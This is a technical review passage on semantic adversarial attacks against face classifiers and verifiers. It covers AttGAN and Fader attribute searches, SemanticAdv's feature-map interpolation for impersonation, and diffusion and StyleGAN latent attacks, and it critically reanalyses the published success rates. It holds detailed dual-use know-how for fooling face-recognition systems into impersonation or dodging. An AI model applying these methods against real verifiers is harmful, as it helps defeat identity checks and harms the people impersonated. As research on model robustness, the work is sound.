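The gradient search may fail here for two reasons, both conjectural. It starts from a single point and moves only in the direction that lowers the loss locally, so it can stop at a local minimum where the label has not changed. AttGAN's limits on attribute values may also interfere. For a photograph of someone with a mustache, the mustache entry starts at 1, the upper limit. If the fixed layer simply clips values outside the range, an entry that passes the limit has zero gradient and is no longer pushed back into range. Fader Networks have more room because their limits, −3 and 3, are far from the labels. Random sampling avoids both problems because it can draw from anywhere in the permitted range.

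An attacker could start the gradient search from the best of the ten random samples. The attack would then do at least as well as random sampling, so the classifier's accuracy with five attributes would be at most 32.8%. The published 70.4% therefore overstates how well the gender classifier resists AttGAN edits.

Changing nose shape alone lowered the gender classifier's accuracy to 14%, but the two cascades that included nose shape lowered it only to 18% and 20%. A cascade can do worse even if the attacker leaves the extra controls unchanged, because the face still passes through the other networks and each reconstructs it imperfectly. The cascade therefore can't reproduce exactly the faces that worked for the nose network. The longer chain may also make the optimization harder. With 500 faces, chance could produce the 4-point gap but is less likely to produce the 6-point gap. Against the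 age classifier, all three cascades did better than nose shape alone, so chaining does not always weaken the attack.

### Whether the classifier was wrong

Changing the shape of a nose defeats a gender classifier on six faces out of seven, a surprising result that the training of Fader Networks may explain. This training removes every clue to the edited attribute from the latent code. If nose shape and gender are correlated in CelebA's labels, those clues include some of the cues to gender. The decoder then has to restore those cues from the nose value, so the nose control partly controls gender. At a value of 3 or −3, the effect could be strong. A classifier that changed its answer would then be right about the new face, although its answer is scored as an error. Joshi and colleagues note that attributes can't be perfectly separated.

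Adding a mustache to a woman's face raises the same problem in the AttGAN experiments. *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis* reports that a gender classifier was most sensitive to lipstick and beards, which is a reason to expect this problem. But strong distortion does not guarantee a successful attack. Joshi and colleagues show single-attribute edits with severe artifacts that the classifier still labels correctly.

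### A shorter step and more attributes

The attack in *Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis*, called SIA, also searches AttGAN's attribute vector, but with 15 attributes and a different update:

a ← Π(a + η · sign(∇ₐL))

L is now the ordinary classification loss, which the attacker wants to increase, and Π clips the result to the permitted range. The step η is 0.25/255, or about 0.001. Over 200 steps an entry can therefore move by at most 0.2, a fifth of the distance from "absent" to "present". If the classifier's own attribute is among the 15, the attacker may change it only slightly. The full attack also alters the pixels of the photograph before it enters AttGAN. An ablation separates the effects, with success rates in percent:

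| What the attacker changes | Eyeglasses | Goatee | Age | Sideburns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (reconstruction only) | 0.02 | 3.49 | 0.15 | 3.32 |
| Pixels of the input photograph | 1.83 | 13.58 | 6.10 | 12.51 |
| Attribute vector | 32.67 | 83.59 | 90.90 | 67.97 |
| Both | 68.20 | 90.51 | 90.38 | 87.08 |

In the reconstruction row, AttGAN's reconstruction errors alone hardly ever fool these classifiers, so almost all of the attribute-only success comes from the search. Joshi and colleagues' figures lack this control. Their AttGAN attack succeeded on roughly 30% of faces when it used five attributes and 60% when it used six. SIA's attribute-only search has a much higher success rate than either against the goatee and age classifiers and a slightly higher one against the sideburns classifier, but it only about matches their five-attribute attack against the eyeglasses classifier. SIA's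 larger number of attributes may explain its higher rates, since many small changes can add up even though no entry moves by more than 0.2.

The classifiers and photographs also differ, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. The SIA experiments attack ResNet-50 classifiers on the first 10,000 images of CelebA, which belong to the dataset's standard training portion. The figures for goatees and sideburns should also be read with caution, because the attacker controls "no beard" and "mustache". In some successes the editor may have removed the goatee, in which case the classifier would be right. Eyeglasses have no such near-duplicate among the 15 attributes, and the attribute-only attack succeeds on only a third of those faces. The success rate for age is 90.9%. Age has no exact duplicate either, but baldness and hair colour can change how old a person looks.

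*Semantic Image Attack for Visual Model Diagnosis* criticizes the attack of Joshi and colleagues for producing unrealistic pictures, and blames the unlimited size of its gradient steps. After 200 steps at the same nominal step size, PSNR was 19.43 dB for their attack and 31.21 dB for the paper's own attack, SIA, with attributes only. But PSNR measures how little the picture has changed, so an attack that moves the attributes further will score worse even if the faces look natural. The comparison also does not match the two attacks for success rate. The criticism does not quite fit the attack as Joshi and colleagues describe it, because they use Adam, which already limits the size of each step, although its steps are about ten times longer than those of SIA.

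Another experiment in the same work compares attacks on an attractiveness classifier using 15 and 20 attributes. The attack with 20 succeeded more often and in fewer steps. This is consistent with Joshi and colleagues' view that extra controls help, but the two sets differ in more than size. Not counting a repeated listing of pale skin, only seven of the original attributes remain in the longer set. Its additions include heavy makeup, high cheekbones and chubbiness, and some of these may simply matter more to a judgment of attractiveness.

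### An independent test on identities

In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks via Diffusion Models*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2023) reran the attack of Joshi and colleagues against a different kind of classifier, a ResNet-18 that identifies which of 307 people a photograph shows with 89% accuracy. It chooses from a fixed list, whereas a verifier compares two photographs. They used AttGAN and varied only age, the setting that gave the best balance between image quality and success in their trials. The attack succeeded on 71.8% of 500 faces. Any of the 306 wrong names counted as a success, which makes the task easier than forcing a particular one.

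Their own attack uses a diffusion model, which generates a picture from noise in a series of small steps. They convert the photograph into the model's noise-like latent code, which has as many numbers as the picture, and then optimize the code, the model's weights or both. The loss keeps the result perceptually close to the photograph while pushing the classifier's output away from its original prediction. With access to the classifier's gradients, the attack succeeded on 99.2% to 100% of faces.

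The diffusion attack also produced better images as measured by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when two sets of images have more similar statistics. Its faces scored between 36.6 and 37.9, compared with 48.92 for the AttGAN attack and 30.67 between two sets of unedited photographs. It took 31 to 37 seconds per face, while the AttGAN attack took 50. The AttGAN attack also succeeded less often. It searched over one named attribute, whereas the diffusion attack searched over a full latent code, and using more attributes might have narrowed the gap in success.

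### From named attributes to latent codes

Work from 2025 and 2026 has continued in that direction. *SemDiff* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) still optimizes semantic attributes, but in the latent space of a diffusion model instead of through an editor's list of labels.

*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) changes a face's StyleGAN3 latent code, whose entries have no names, until a CelebA classifier changes its output. It then uses scores for the dataset's named attributes to describe what changed in the face. For example, facial hair was associated with masculinity, and thinner eyebrows with age. The labels explained the age and attractiveness classifiers better than the gender classifier, because CelebA has no label for hair length. The missing label also limits attribute-vector attacks. If a gender classifier relies on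 hair length, an attacker whose editor learned CelebA's labels cannot directly control that feature.

The most recent of these attacks, BoundStyle, comes from Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *StyleAT*. They attack face recognition models, mainly by dodging, and also search StyleGAN3's latent code. The attacker first finds a code l that reproduces the photograph, then fine-tunes the generator so that it preserves the person's identity better. The search looks for a change δ to the code that makes the edited face less similar to another photograph of the same person:

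δ ← δ − α · g / ‖g‖∞

Here g is the gradient of the similarity and α is the step size. Dividing by the largest entry of g fixes the length of the largest move, much as Adam and the sign function do in the attribute searches. If the L2 norm of δ exceeds a limit β, the attacker scales δ down. The limit is meant to keep the person recognizable. Joshi and colleagues rely on the range of each attribute for this.

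BoundStyle also starts from a random point within the limit, which Shapira and colleagues regard as critical for attacks used in training. In Joshi and colleagues' AttGAN experiments, random guesses found solutions that the gradient search missed, which suggests a weakness that random starts address. Shapira and colleagues report that BoundStyle is about 9.5 times faster than DiffPrivate, a diffusion-based attack they consider the strongest before BoundStyle.

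A latent code gives the attacker more freedom than a short attribute vector, but it can also make the cause of an error harder to identify. Shapira and colleagues found evidence that DiffPrivate adds imperceptible pixel patterns alongside its visible edits, so some of its success may come from the kind of noise that pixel-bounded attacks use. They found no clear sign of this in BoundStyle. Five or six attribute values give the attacker much less freedom to create a hidden pattern, so successful attribute-vector attacks are easier to interpret, even when there are fewer of them.

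## Why a few attribute controls make a weak attack on face verification

Searching an attribute vector can defeat a gender classifier, but a similar search almost never made a face verifier accept one person as another. Qiu and colleagues ran that search with StarGAN as a baseline for their own attack, SemanticAdv. They generated

x* = G(x, αc + (1 − α)c_new)

where c is the attribute vector of the original photograph x, c_new is the same vector with one attribute added or removed, and α is a number from 0 to 1. The attacker adjusts only α, looking for the value that brings the embedding of x* closest to the victim's. For a person without eyeglasses, α = 1 returns the reconstructed face, α = 0 adds the glasses in full, and α = 0.3 gives StarGAN an eyeglasses value of 0.7. Qiu and colleagues call this attribute-space interpolation.

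### No better than an ordinary edit

The table shows how often each of four verifiers accepted the edited face as the chosen victim, at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000. The unoptimized edits use c_new without any search, and a person counts as a success if any of the 17 edits passes. The last column gives the percentages as numbers of people out of 1,280.

| Verifier | Optimized α | Unoptimized edits, best of 17 | People |
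|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, softmax loss | 0.16% | 0.16% | 2 |
| ResNet-101, softmax loss | 0.08% | 0.08% | 1 |
| ResNet-50, cosine loss | 0.16% | 0.16% | 2 |
| ResNet-101, cosine loss | 0.31% | 0.31% | 4 |

Optimizing α appears to have gained nothing, since the optimized edits did no better than the unoptimized ones on any verifier. The search includes the full edit (α = 0), so if it works, it should do at least as well as the unoptimized edits. The comparison is not quite exact, because Qiu and colleagues corrected the photographs for StarGAN's reconstruction error before making the unoptimized edits, while the formula above uses the uncorrected photograph.

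Even the few successes may have had little to do with the edits. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a verifier should accept one or two of 1,280 pairs of different people without any attack. Qiu and colleagues also passed the corrected photographs through StarGAN with their attributes unchanged, and the cosine-loss ResNet-101 accepted 0.23% of them, or three people, so the edits may account for only one of the four people in the table. At the stricter rates of 3 in 10,000 and 1 in 10,000, the unoptimized edits failed for everyone on all four verifiers. Optimizing α also gave a 0.00% success rate on the softmax ResNet-101 when the attack aimed at the strictest threshold.

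The choice of attributes probably contributed to the failure. Qiu and colleagues picked 17 that they describe as identity-preserving, mostly related to facial expression and hair colour. A verifier learns to give one person similar embeddings whether or not they smile or dye their hair, so these controls change properties it is trained to ignore.

Impersonation also requires the embedding to move in a particular direction. Suppose embeddings have 512 dimensions, a common size, and the attacker's embedding starts at right angles to the victim's. If an edit turned the attacker's embedding by 90 degrees in a random direction, its cosine similarity to the victim's would typically be about 0.04 in magnitude. A match requires about 0.38 at the softmax ResNet-101's looser threshold, if its distances are squared. Dodging would be much easier under the same assumptions, since a turn of more than about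 68 degrees in any direction would be enough. This estimate is rough because real edits do not move embeddings at random, but it suggests why a large visible change can bring the attacker no closer to the victim.

### What the test leaves open

Qiu and colleagues varied one number between two endpoints and targeted a chosen identity. They did not report a joint search over all 17 attributes, values outside the range from 0 to 1, or dodging. The near-zero success rates therefore don't establish that every attribute-vector attack on a verifier would fail.

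Joshi and colleagues' attack on a gender classifier had more attributes to vary and a wider range of values, and it only had to flip a two-way label. But the number of attributes can't fully explain the gap, because their single-attribute attacks also succeeded on roughly half the faces or more. The different editors and target models could have contributed too.

Some evidence suggests that searching a face's parameters can produce an impersonation. *Is Face Recognition Safe from Realizable Attacks?* (2022) describes a search over the parameter vector of a face synthesizer, starting from the parameters of the victim's own face. The attackers chose their victims beforehand and succeeded only when attacker and victim had similar attributes. An attacker who can choose a similar-looking victim needs to change less of the face. Evasion also failed, because the system still had the attacker's face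 in its gallery and identified it correctly.

*Adv-Attribute* (2022) lets the attacker vary each named attribute in many directions. It represents an attribute by a latent vector for StyleGAN, whereas StarGAN uses a single label, and adds learned noise to that vector to bring the face closer to the victim's.

### The synthetic experiment

Qiu and colleagues conjecture that attribute-space interpolation fails because it leaves the attacker too little room to manipulate the face. Joshi and colleagues had studied the same idea on artificial data, where they could set the number of controls exactly.

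They drew 500 samples in 100 dimensions from a mixture of ten Gaussian distributions. Each distribution was centred on an image of a different handwritten digit from 0 to 9, shrunk to 10 by 10 pixels. Digits 0 to 4 formed one class and 5 to 9 the other. A two-layer neural network separated the classes with 99.6% test accuracy.

Joshi and colleagues then attacked this network with k controls. Let U be a matrix with 100 rows and k columns, whose columns have unit length and are at right angles to one another. The additive attack moves the image along these directions:

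x̃ = x + Uz

where z is a list of k numbers that the attacker chooses. The multiplicative attack rescales the image's own components along them:

x̃ = U · diag(δ) · Uᵀx

Here δ also has k entries. Joshi and colleagues treat the additive attack as a stand-in for PGD and the multiplicative one as closer to an attribute editor, because it has the form of a small autoencoder with k hidden units. They also ran both attacks with a ReLU on the output.

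The network's accuracy fell as k increased. The additive attack was stronger than the multiplicative one at every k, and adding the ReLU weakened both. Joshi and colleagues conclude that more nonlinear transformations make weaker attacks. They find this somewhat surprising and leave it for later study.

Without ReLU, the two attacks may differ because how much the multiplicative attack can change an image depends on the image itself. If x has almost no component along a direction, multiplying that component by a moderate number changes little, whereas the additive attack can move freely along that direction. Nonlinearity doesn't explain the difference, because for a fixed image both attacks are linear in δ. The multiplicative attack also discards every part of the image outside the k directions, so increasing k both gives the attacker more controls and preserves more of the image. The experiment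 does not separate these effects. ReLU removes any change that pushes a pixel below zero, so it is not very surprising that the attack is weaker with it.

In Joshi and colleagues' results on Fader Networks, every three-attribute attack lowered the gender classifier's accuracy more than any single-attribute attack did. Yet they introduce this analysis by writing that single-attribute attacks are more powerful than multi-attribute ones. They probably swapped the two terms by accident, because in the next sentence they argue that more degrees of freedom should make an attack more effective.

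### The subspace theorem

Joshi and colleagues also prove a bound for the additive attack in a simpler setting. The data come from two Gaussian distributions with centres θ and −θ and standard deviation σ in every direction, where σ is at most √d in d dimensions. The target is a linear classifier that outputs the sign of ⟨w, x⟩, the inner product of the image x with a unit vector w. The attacker may add any Uz that changes no pixel by more than ε. The robust classification error β is the probability that at least one permitted change makes the classifier wrong.

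Write m = ⟨w, θ⟩ for the average margin by which the classifier is right, and let

r = k · ‖U‖_{∞,1} · ‖wᵀU‖_∞ · ε

The factor ‖wᵀU‖_∞ is the largest overlap between w and any one of the k directions. The factor ‖U‖_{∞,1} limits how large the entries of z can get when no pixel moves by more than ε. If m ≥ r, the theorem states that

β ≤ exp(−(m − r)² / 2σ²)

Joshi and colleagues begin the proof by relaxing the constraint on the attacker. If no pixel moves by more than ε, then every entry of z is at most ‖U‖_{∞,1} · ε in size. They let each entry vary independently within that limit, which allows some changes that the pixel limit rules out. This can only increase the error, so a bound for the relaxed attack also holds for the real one.

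Within the box, the attacker does best by setting every entry of z to its limit, with the sign that lowers the score. The total reduction is then the limit times the sum of the k overlaps between w and the columns of U. That sum is at most k times the largest overlap, so the attack can lower the score by at most r.

The last step is to bound how often the score for the correct class is low enough that reducing it by r changes its sign. This score follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) provides the tail bound that gives the exponential, and uses it to bound the error when the attacker can change every pixel independently.

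In this example, m = 5, σ = 2, and the product of the two norm terms and ε is fixed at 0.5, so r = 0.5k. The last column of the table gives the exact error if an attacker could lower every score by r.

| Controls k | Reduction r | Upper bound on β | Exact error if the attacker achieves r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.006 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 6 | 3 | 0.61 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.50 |

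A bound of 0.61 means that no attack of this kind can cause errors on more than 61% of inputs. The true figure could still be 1%, or no higher than without an attack. The guarantee against the attacker gets weaker as k increases, but that does not prove that any attack succeeds. Joshi and colleagues present their bounds as demonstrating that such adversarial examples exist, but the evidence for that comes from their experiments, because an upper bound on error cannot show it.

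Holding the norm terms fixed is also a simplification, because both depend on U. If the attacker keeps the old directions and adds new ones, neither term can shrink and either may grow, so r can rise faster than in the table. The norm terms can also depend on the number of pixels, although Joshi and colleagues describe their result as depending on the number of attributes where the earlier one depends on the number of pixels. For example, for a single direction spread evenly over 100 pixels, ‖U‖_{∞,1} is √100 = 10.

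The bound can also be very loose. Suppose w has 100 equal entries of 0.1 and the attacker controls all 100 pixels separately. The attacker can reduce the score by at most 100 × 0.1 × ε = 10ε, but the theorem's formula gives r = 100 × 100 × 0.1 × ε = 1,000ε. Part of the bound's growth with k therefore comes from the method of proof rather than from the attacker becoming more powerful.

### Why the directions matter

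A single well-chosen control can lower the score as much as controlling every pixel separately. Suppose the attacker in the same example can move only along the direction w. Moving until every pixel has changed by ε lowers the score by 10ε, as much as an attacker with 100 separate controls could achieve. Moving at right angles to w would not change the score.

Lower bounds, which can guarantee that an attack succeeds, make this dependence explicit. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, study binary classifiers when the attacker may move only within a subspace, by an L2 distance of at most ε. If the classifier's gradient changes smoothly and ε is not too large,

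fooling rate ≥ P(margin ≤ αε/2) − δ − γ

The margin is the classifier's output divided by the length of its gradient, which is roughly the distance to the decision boundary. In this formula, α is the fraction of the gradient's length that lies inside the subspace, for all but a share δ of inputs. γ is the share of inputs where the gradient is weak. The number of dimensions affects the formula only through α, which is about √(k/d) for a random subspace of k out of d dimensions.

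The gender classifier that Joshi and colleagues attacked has 196,608 inputs. For six random directions in that input space, α would be about 0.0055, so the attacker would need a change roughly 180 times as large as one along the full gradient. But Dohmatob and colleagues also show that a few directions can be enough if many inputs have similar gradients. In their experiments on small networks, they moved every image along one shared direction, and the fooling rate rose quickly with ε.

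Measurements on larger models give similar scaling for random subspaces. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, restricted PGD to random subspaces and attacked classifiers trained on MNIST, CIFAR10 and ImageNet. Success depended almost entirely on

ε · (k/d)^(1/q)

where q = 1 for an L-infinity cap and q = 2 for an L2 cap. At a fixed ε, the success rate fell significantly only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the dimensions. Six attributes are far below that share. Under the L-infinity rule, six random pixel values out of 196,608 would need a cap 32,768 times as large to match an attack on all of them, far more than the pixel range allows.

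Yet three Fader attributes were enough to defeat the gender classifier on nearly every face. The edits were very large, and their directions were not random, since an attribute control can also change cues to gender. Godfrey and colleagues' scaling rule probably understates what attribute controls can do because, as they note, most attackers choose their subspace more carefully than at random. The rule also assumes that the attacker adds a change within a fixed subspace, whereas an editor's output follows a curved path as the attribute values change.

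To impersonate someone, an attacker needs to change the image along the gradient of the distance to the victim's embedding. This gradient differs between victims, and a control for hair colour or smiling can match it only by luck. Feature-map interpolation gives the attacker a separate weight for every entry of a feature map, so many small changes can combine into the direction needed for a given victim. This method succeeded on nearly every face with the same editor and verifiers.

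## Interpolating feature maps with SemanticAdv

Qiu and colleagues presented SemanticAdv at the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2020. The attack splits StarGAN at a middle layer into an encoder, which turns a photograph and an attribute vector into a feature map, and a decoder, which turns a feature map into a picture. The attacker runs the encoder twice on the same photograph, once with the person's true attributes and once with a single attribute added or removed, then searches for a mixture of the two feature maps that the decoder turns into a face the verifier accepts as the victim.

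### Mixing two feature maps

To correct for StarGAN's reconstruction error, the attacker first looks for a slightly different input x′ that StarGAN turns back into the original photograph x:

x′ = argmin ‖G(x′, c) − x‖

Here G is StarGAN and c is the true attribute vector. The released attack script, *verification_attack.py*, finds x′ with 300 Adam steps at a learning rate of 0.01, and adds a second term that keeps x′ itself close to x. The correction does not produce an impersonation on its own, since each of the four verifiers accepted at most one of the 1,280 corrected photographs as the victim.

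With c_new as the vector in which one attribute has changed, the attacker computes two feature maps and mixes them:

f = G_enc(x′, c), f_new = G_enc(x′, c_new)

f\* = β ⊙ f + (1 − β) ⊙ f_new

x\* = G_dec(f\*)

The tensor β has the same shape as the feature maps, with entries between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two arrays entry by entry. The decoder returns the reconstructed face when every entry of β is 1 and the full edit when every entry is 0. For example, if an entry is 2.0 in the original map and 1.2 in the edited one, a weight of 0.25 gives 0.25 × 2.0 + 0.75 × 1.2 = 1.4.

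The two feature maps stay fixed during the search, so each step has to run only the decoder and the verifier. The chain rule gives the gradient of the loss L for a single weight:

∂L/∂βᵢ = (fᵢ − f_new,ᵢ) · ∂L/∂f\*ᵢ

Each weight can move its mixed entry by at most the gap between the two feature maps at that entry, so it has no effect where the maps agree. Because Adam rescales the gradients, weights at entries with a tiny gap may change as fast as those at entries with a large one, but their effect on the image stays small. How much an attacker can achieve with an attribute therefore depends on how many entries of the feature map the edit changes, and by how much.

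### The loss and its stopping threshold

The attacker chooses β to minimize

L = max(κ, Φ(x\*, x_tgt)) + λ · L_smooth(β)

where x_tgt is the victim's photograph and Φ is the distance between the two embeddings. The second term penalizes differences between neighbouring weights:

L_smooth(β) = Σ ‖β_{h+1,w} − β_{h,w}‖² + Σ ‖β_{h,w+1} − β_{h,w}‖²

The indices h and w give the row and column in the feature map, and β_{h,w} lists the weights for all channels at that position. Qiu and colleagues add this penalty because β has far more entries than the attribute vector. The penalty favours broad patches of similar weights over isolated spikes, much as a denoising filter does for pixels. It doesn't compare channels with one another, so an attacker could give each channel its own weight, constant across all positions, and incur no penalty.

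While the distance is above κ, the verifier's threshold at the chosen G-FPR, the optimizer balances reducing the distance against smoothing β. Below κ, it only smooths β. Smoothing may push the distance back above κ, which makes the first term active again. Many finished faces therefore probably lie just inside the threshold.

For the softmax ResNet-101, Qiu and colleagues add a fourth threshold, κ = 0.30, to the three given earlier. It keeps the false positive rate below 1 in 10,000. They use it only for faces meant to deceive commercial services and for a study of image quality.

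Qiu and colleagues run Adam for up to 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, or for up to 200 steps at 0.05 when κ is 0.30. If Adam adjusts β directly, either setting allows more than enough steps for every weight to move from 0 to 1. The defaults in *verification_attack.py* are a λ of 0.01, a threshold of 1.244 and 200 steps at 0.05, so running it unchanged does not reproduce the published settings for that threshold.

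### Success over 17 attributes

In the main experiment, each of the 1,280 attackers impersonates one other person from CelebA. *verification_attack.py* pairs each attacker with the person 2,000 places further down the list, so the pairing does not depend on resemblance or gender. With 17 attributes, the experiment produces 21,760 adversarial faces for each verifier and threshold.

The edits add or remove blond or wavy hair, bangs, a receding hairline, eyeglasses, earrings, heavy makeup, lipstick, rosy cheeks, pale skin, bushy or arched eyebrows, bags under the eyes, a smile or a slightly open mouth, or change whether the face looks young or chubby. Only two of these edits concern expression and one concerns hair colour, and changing age or chubbiness alters features that people use to recognize one another. Qiu and colleagues therefore describe the edits loosely when they call them identity-preserving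 and mainly about expression and hair colour.

The four verifiers were good models for 2019, with accuracies between 99.27% and 99.67% on Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard set of photographs taken in uncontrolled conditions. On a harder test that pairs frontal photographs with profiles, they scored between 90.24% and 95.07%.

At least one of the 17 edits succeeded for every attacker against every verifier, at all three false positive rates. The table gives the average success rate and the "worst" rate, which requires all 17 edits to succeed. Each row uses the same false positive rate for generating and testing the faces.

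| False positive rate | Measure | ResNet-50, softmax | ResNet-101, softmax | ResNet-50, cosine | ResNet-101, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Average | 98.98% | 99.29% | 99.97% | 99.99% |
| | Worst | 91.95% | 93.98% | 99.53% | 99.77% |
| 3 in 10,000 | Average | 97.72% | 97.35% | 99.92% | 99.72% |
| | Worst | 83.75% | 79.06% | 98.98% | 96.64% |
| 1 in 10,000 | Average | 83.53% | 76.64% | 95.57% | 91.13% |
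| | Worst | 33.59% | 19.84% | 67.03% | 48.67% |

Attribute-space interpolation succeeded for at most four of the 1,280 people at the loosest of these settings. Feature-map interpolation succeeded on average for about 13 of the 17 edits per person even in its hardest case, the softmax ResNet-101 at 1 in 10,000.

Successes cluster in particular pairs of attacker and victim. All 17 edits of a face succeeded for 19.84% of people, or 254. If the edits succeeded independently, with an average rate of 76.64%, this would happen for at most 1.1% of people. Some attackers can apparently reach their victim's embedding through any of the edits, while whether others succeed depends on the attribute.

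The cosine-loss verifiers were easier to fool than the softmax ones at every setting, although they were slightly more accurate in most comparisons. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the cosine models are more vulnerable, but part of the difference may come from the thresholds. At a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000, the cosine ResNet-101 accepts distances up to 0.809, compared with 0.597 for the softmax version, so an attacker who starts at the same distance from the victim has to reduce it by less.

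### Which layer to mix

Qiu and colleagues also compared five layers of StarGAN on the softmax ResNet-101. The third column follows from the feature map sizes in their supplement.

| Where the attacker mixes | Feature map | Weights | Success at 1 in 1,000 | Success at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First map after the last shrinking step | 512 × 28 × 28 | 401,408 | 99.38% | 59.53% |
| Second map after that step | 512 × 28 × 28 | 401,408 | 100.00% | 98.44% |
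| Last map before the first enlarging step | 512 × 28 × 28 | 401,408 | 100.00% | 99.45% |
| After the first enlarging step | 256 × 56 × 56 | 802,816 | 100.00% | 97.58% |
| After the second enlarging step | 128 × 112 × 112 | 1,605,632 | 99.69% | 73.52% |
| Attribute vector | – | 1 | 0.08% | 0.00% |

SemanticAdv uses the last feature map before upsampling in all its other experiments. The comparison at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 hardly distinguishes the layers, since interpolating at any of them succeeds on more than 99% of faces.

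At 1 in 10,000, the number of weights does not determine success. The final map has four times as many weights as the chosen one but succeeds less often, and the earliest map has as many as the chosen one but does worst. Qiu and colleagues' conjecture about room to manipulate the face fits the gap in success between one weight and several hundred thousand, but it does not explain the differences among the feature maps.

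StarGAN's normalization may explain the low success rate for the earliest map. It cancels much of a label's effect in the first layer, so the original and edited maps may still be similar a few layers later, and mixing them would change little. Success rises from 59.53% to 98.44% one layer further on, perhaps because the two maps differ more by then.

The lower rate after the second enlarging step may have a different cause. Only the last part of the decoder remains, so each weight affects a small patch of the picture, and the attacker can't use the earlier layers to make larger changes. The smoothness penalty could also have a stronger effect on the larger grid, which has about 16 times as many neighbouring pairs of positions. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

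The chosen layer's 99.45% success rate differs from both the "best" rate of 100% and the average of 76.64% reported elsewhere for the same verifier and threshold. Every success rate in the layer comparison corresponds to a whole number of people out of 1,280, which suggests one result per person. Qiu and colleagues may have used a single attribute for the comparison or a separate run with the "best" rule. The ranking of the layers is therefore more informative than the exact percentages.

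### Why pale skin works better than arched eyebrows

At the looser threshold of 1 in 1,000, edits to nearly every attribute succeed almost 100% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, edits such as a slightly open mouth and arched eyebrows succeed on fewer than half of the faces, while the success rates for pale skin and eyeglasses fall much less.

Qiu and colleagues observe that edits of local shapes, such as mouths and earrings, work less well as attacks than edits of hair colour or of the whole face. They infer that the verifiers have learned to handle local changes of shape better than changes of colour. This is plausible, since the outline of a mouth or eyebrow varies between photographs of the same person, and training should make the verifier tolerate that variation. But lighting and makeup also change colours between photographs, so by the same argument the verifier should tolerate paler skin.

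The size of each edit may also explain the ranking. Slightly opening the mouth changes a small part of the face, so the original and edited feature maps are nearly the same elsewhere and most of the 401,408 weights have little effect. Pale skin changes the whole face, which makes many more weights useful. If so, the ranking reflects how much freedom each edit gives the attacker and is weak evidence of how well the verifier tolerates the attribute itself. Eyeglasses fit this explanation better than one based on shape versus colour. They are local objects with a definite shape, but they add strong lines around the eyes, a region that probably provides much of the information a verifier uses to identify a face.

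Khedr, Xiong and He (2023), in *Semantic Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition through Significant Attributes*, object that earlier attacks change one attribute without considering which attributes matter in the particular image. At a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000, SemanticAdv already succeeds so often that choosing the attribute better would help little. At 1 in 10,000, its success rate against the softmax ResNet-101 averages 76.64% across 17 attributes but reaches 100% with the best attribute for each face, so an attacker who could predict that attribute would avoid many failed attempts.

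### Facial landmarks

A test on a different kind of model helps to distinguish the two explanations. Qiu and colleagues used the same attack on the Face Alignment Network, which marks 68 points, such as the corners of the eyes and mouth, on a photograph of a face. In one task, the attacker tries to rotate the predicted eye points by 90 degrees, and in the other, to push all the predicted points out of a box in the middle of the picture. The search runs for up to 2,000 Adam steps at a learning rate of 0.05, with λ at 0.01. The adversarial term is the Houdini loss, which is designed for models whose output has many parts, such as a set of points.

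The supplement by Qiu and colleagues gives a score for eight attributes, with lower values for stronger attacks:

| Edited attribute | Rotating the eyes | Pushing points out of the box |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 28.04 | 45.98 |
| Arched eyebrows | 23.42 | 33.85 |
| Smiling | 19.21 | 25.44 |
| Young | 17.28 | 23.04 |
| Bangs | 15.99 | 20.03 |
| Blond hair | 14.03 | 17.42 |
| Rosy cheeks | 13.24 | 16.65 |
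| Pale skin | 10.72 | 13.51 |
| Eyeglasses | 8.58 | 7.51 |

The rotation score is the average distance between two sets of points, as a percentage of the square root of the face box's area. The formula in the supplement compares the predicted points with the true ones, but a lower score would then mean a more accurate model, so the distances were presumably measured from the attacker's target positions. The definition of the second score has a similar problem. It counts points outside the box, which would make eyeglasses the worst choice for the attacker, so the figures probably give the percentage still inside.

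The eight attributes rank in the same order on both tasks, with eyeglasses and pale skin among the strongest and arched eyebrows among the weakest, much as in face verification. The landmark model was not trained to tell people apart, so its training does not explain why it would tolerate the same attribute changes as a verifier. The shared pattern is easier to explain if it comes from StarGAN's edits, although both models could also be generally vulnerable to colour changes.

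### Street scenes

Qiu and colleagues also adapted the attack to street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset. They targeted DRN-D-22, a segmentation model that assigns every pixel to a class such as road, car or pedestrian. Instead of StarGAN, they used an editor that generates a street scene from a map of where each object is. The attacker inserts an object, such as a car, beside a pedestrian and then mixes the feature maps of the original and edited layouts so that the segmentation model fails to detect the pedestrian. In another example, the model labels a cyclist as a pedestrian after the attacker inserts a car.

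The supplement reports a success rate of 83.8 ± 11.2%, measured as the percentage of pixels that match the attacker's target map. This is a weaker result than deceiving the model in 83.8% of scenes. If the target map differs from the model's ordinary output only around one pedestrian, most of the road, sky and buildings already match before the attack starts. To judge how much the attack added, we would need the percentage that matched on the original scene. The experiment does show that the method works with another editor, since the method requires only two feature maps and a decoder that can turn a mixture of them into a picture.

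### More weights than pixels

Whether SemanticAdv's output is still an attribute edit depends largely on what the attacker can do with β. StarGAN normally has 256 channels at its narrowest point, which would give β 256 × 28 × 28 = 200,704 weights for a 112 × 112 picture. However, *verification_attack.py* doubles the width of StarGAN's first layer from 64 filters to 128, which doubles the later layers too, and the supplement confirms that the layer Qiu and colleagues mix has 512 channels. β therefore has 401,408 weights, almost 11 for each of the picture's 37,632 numbers that a pixel-bounded attack could change.

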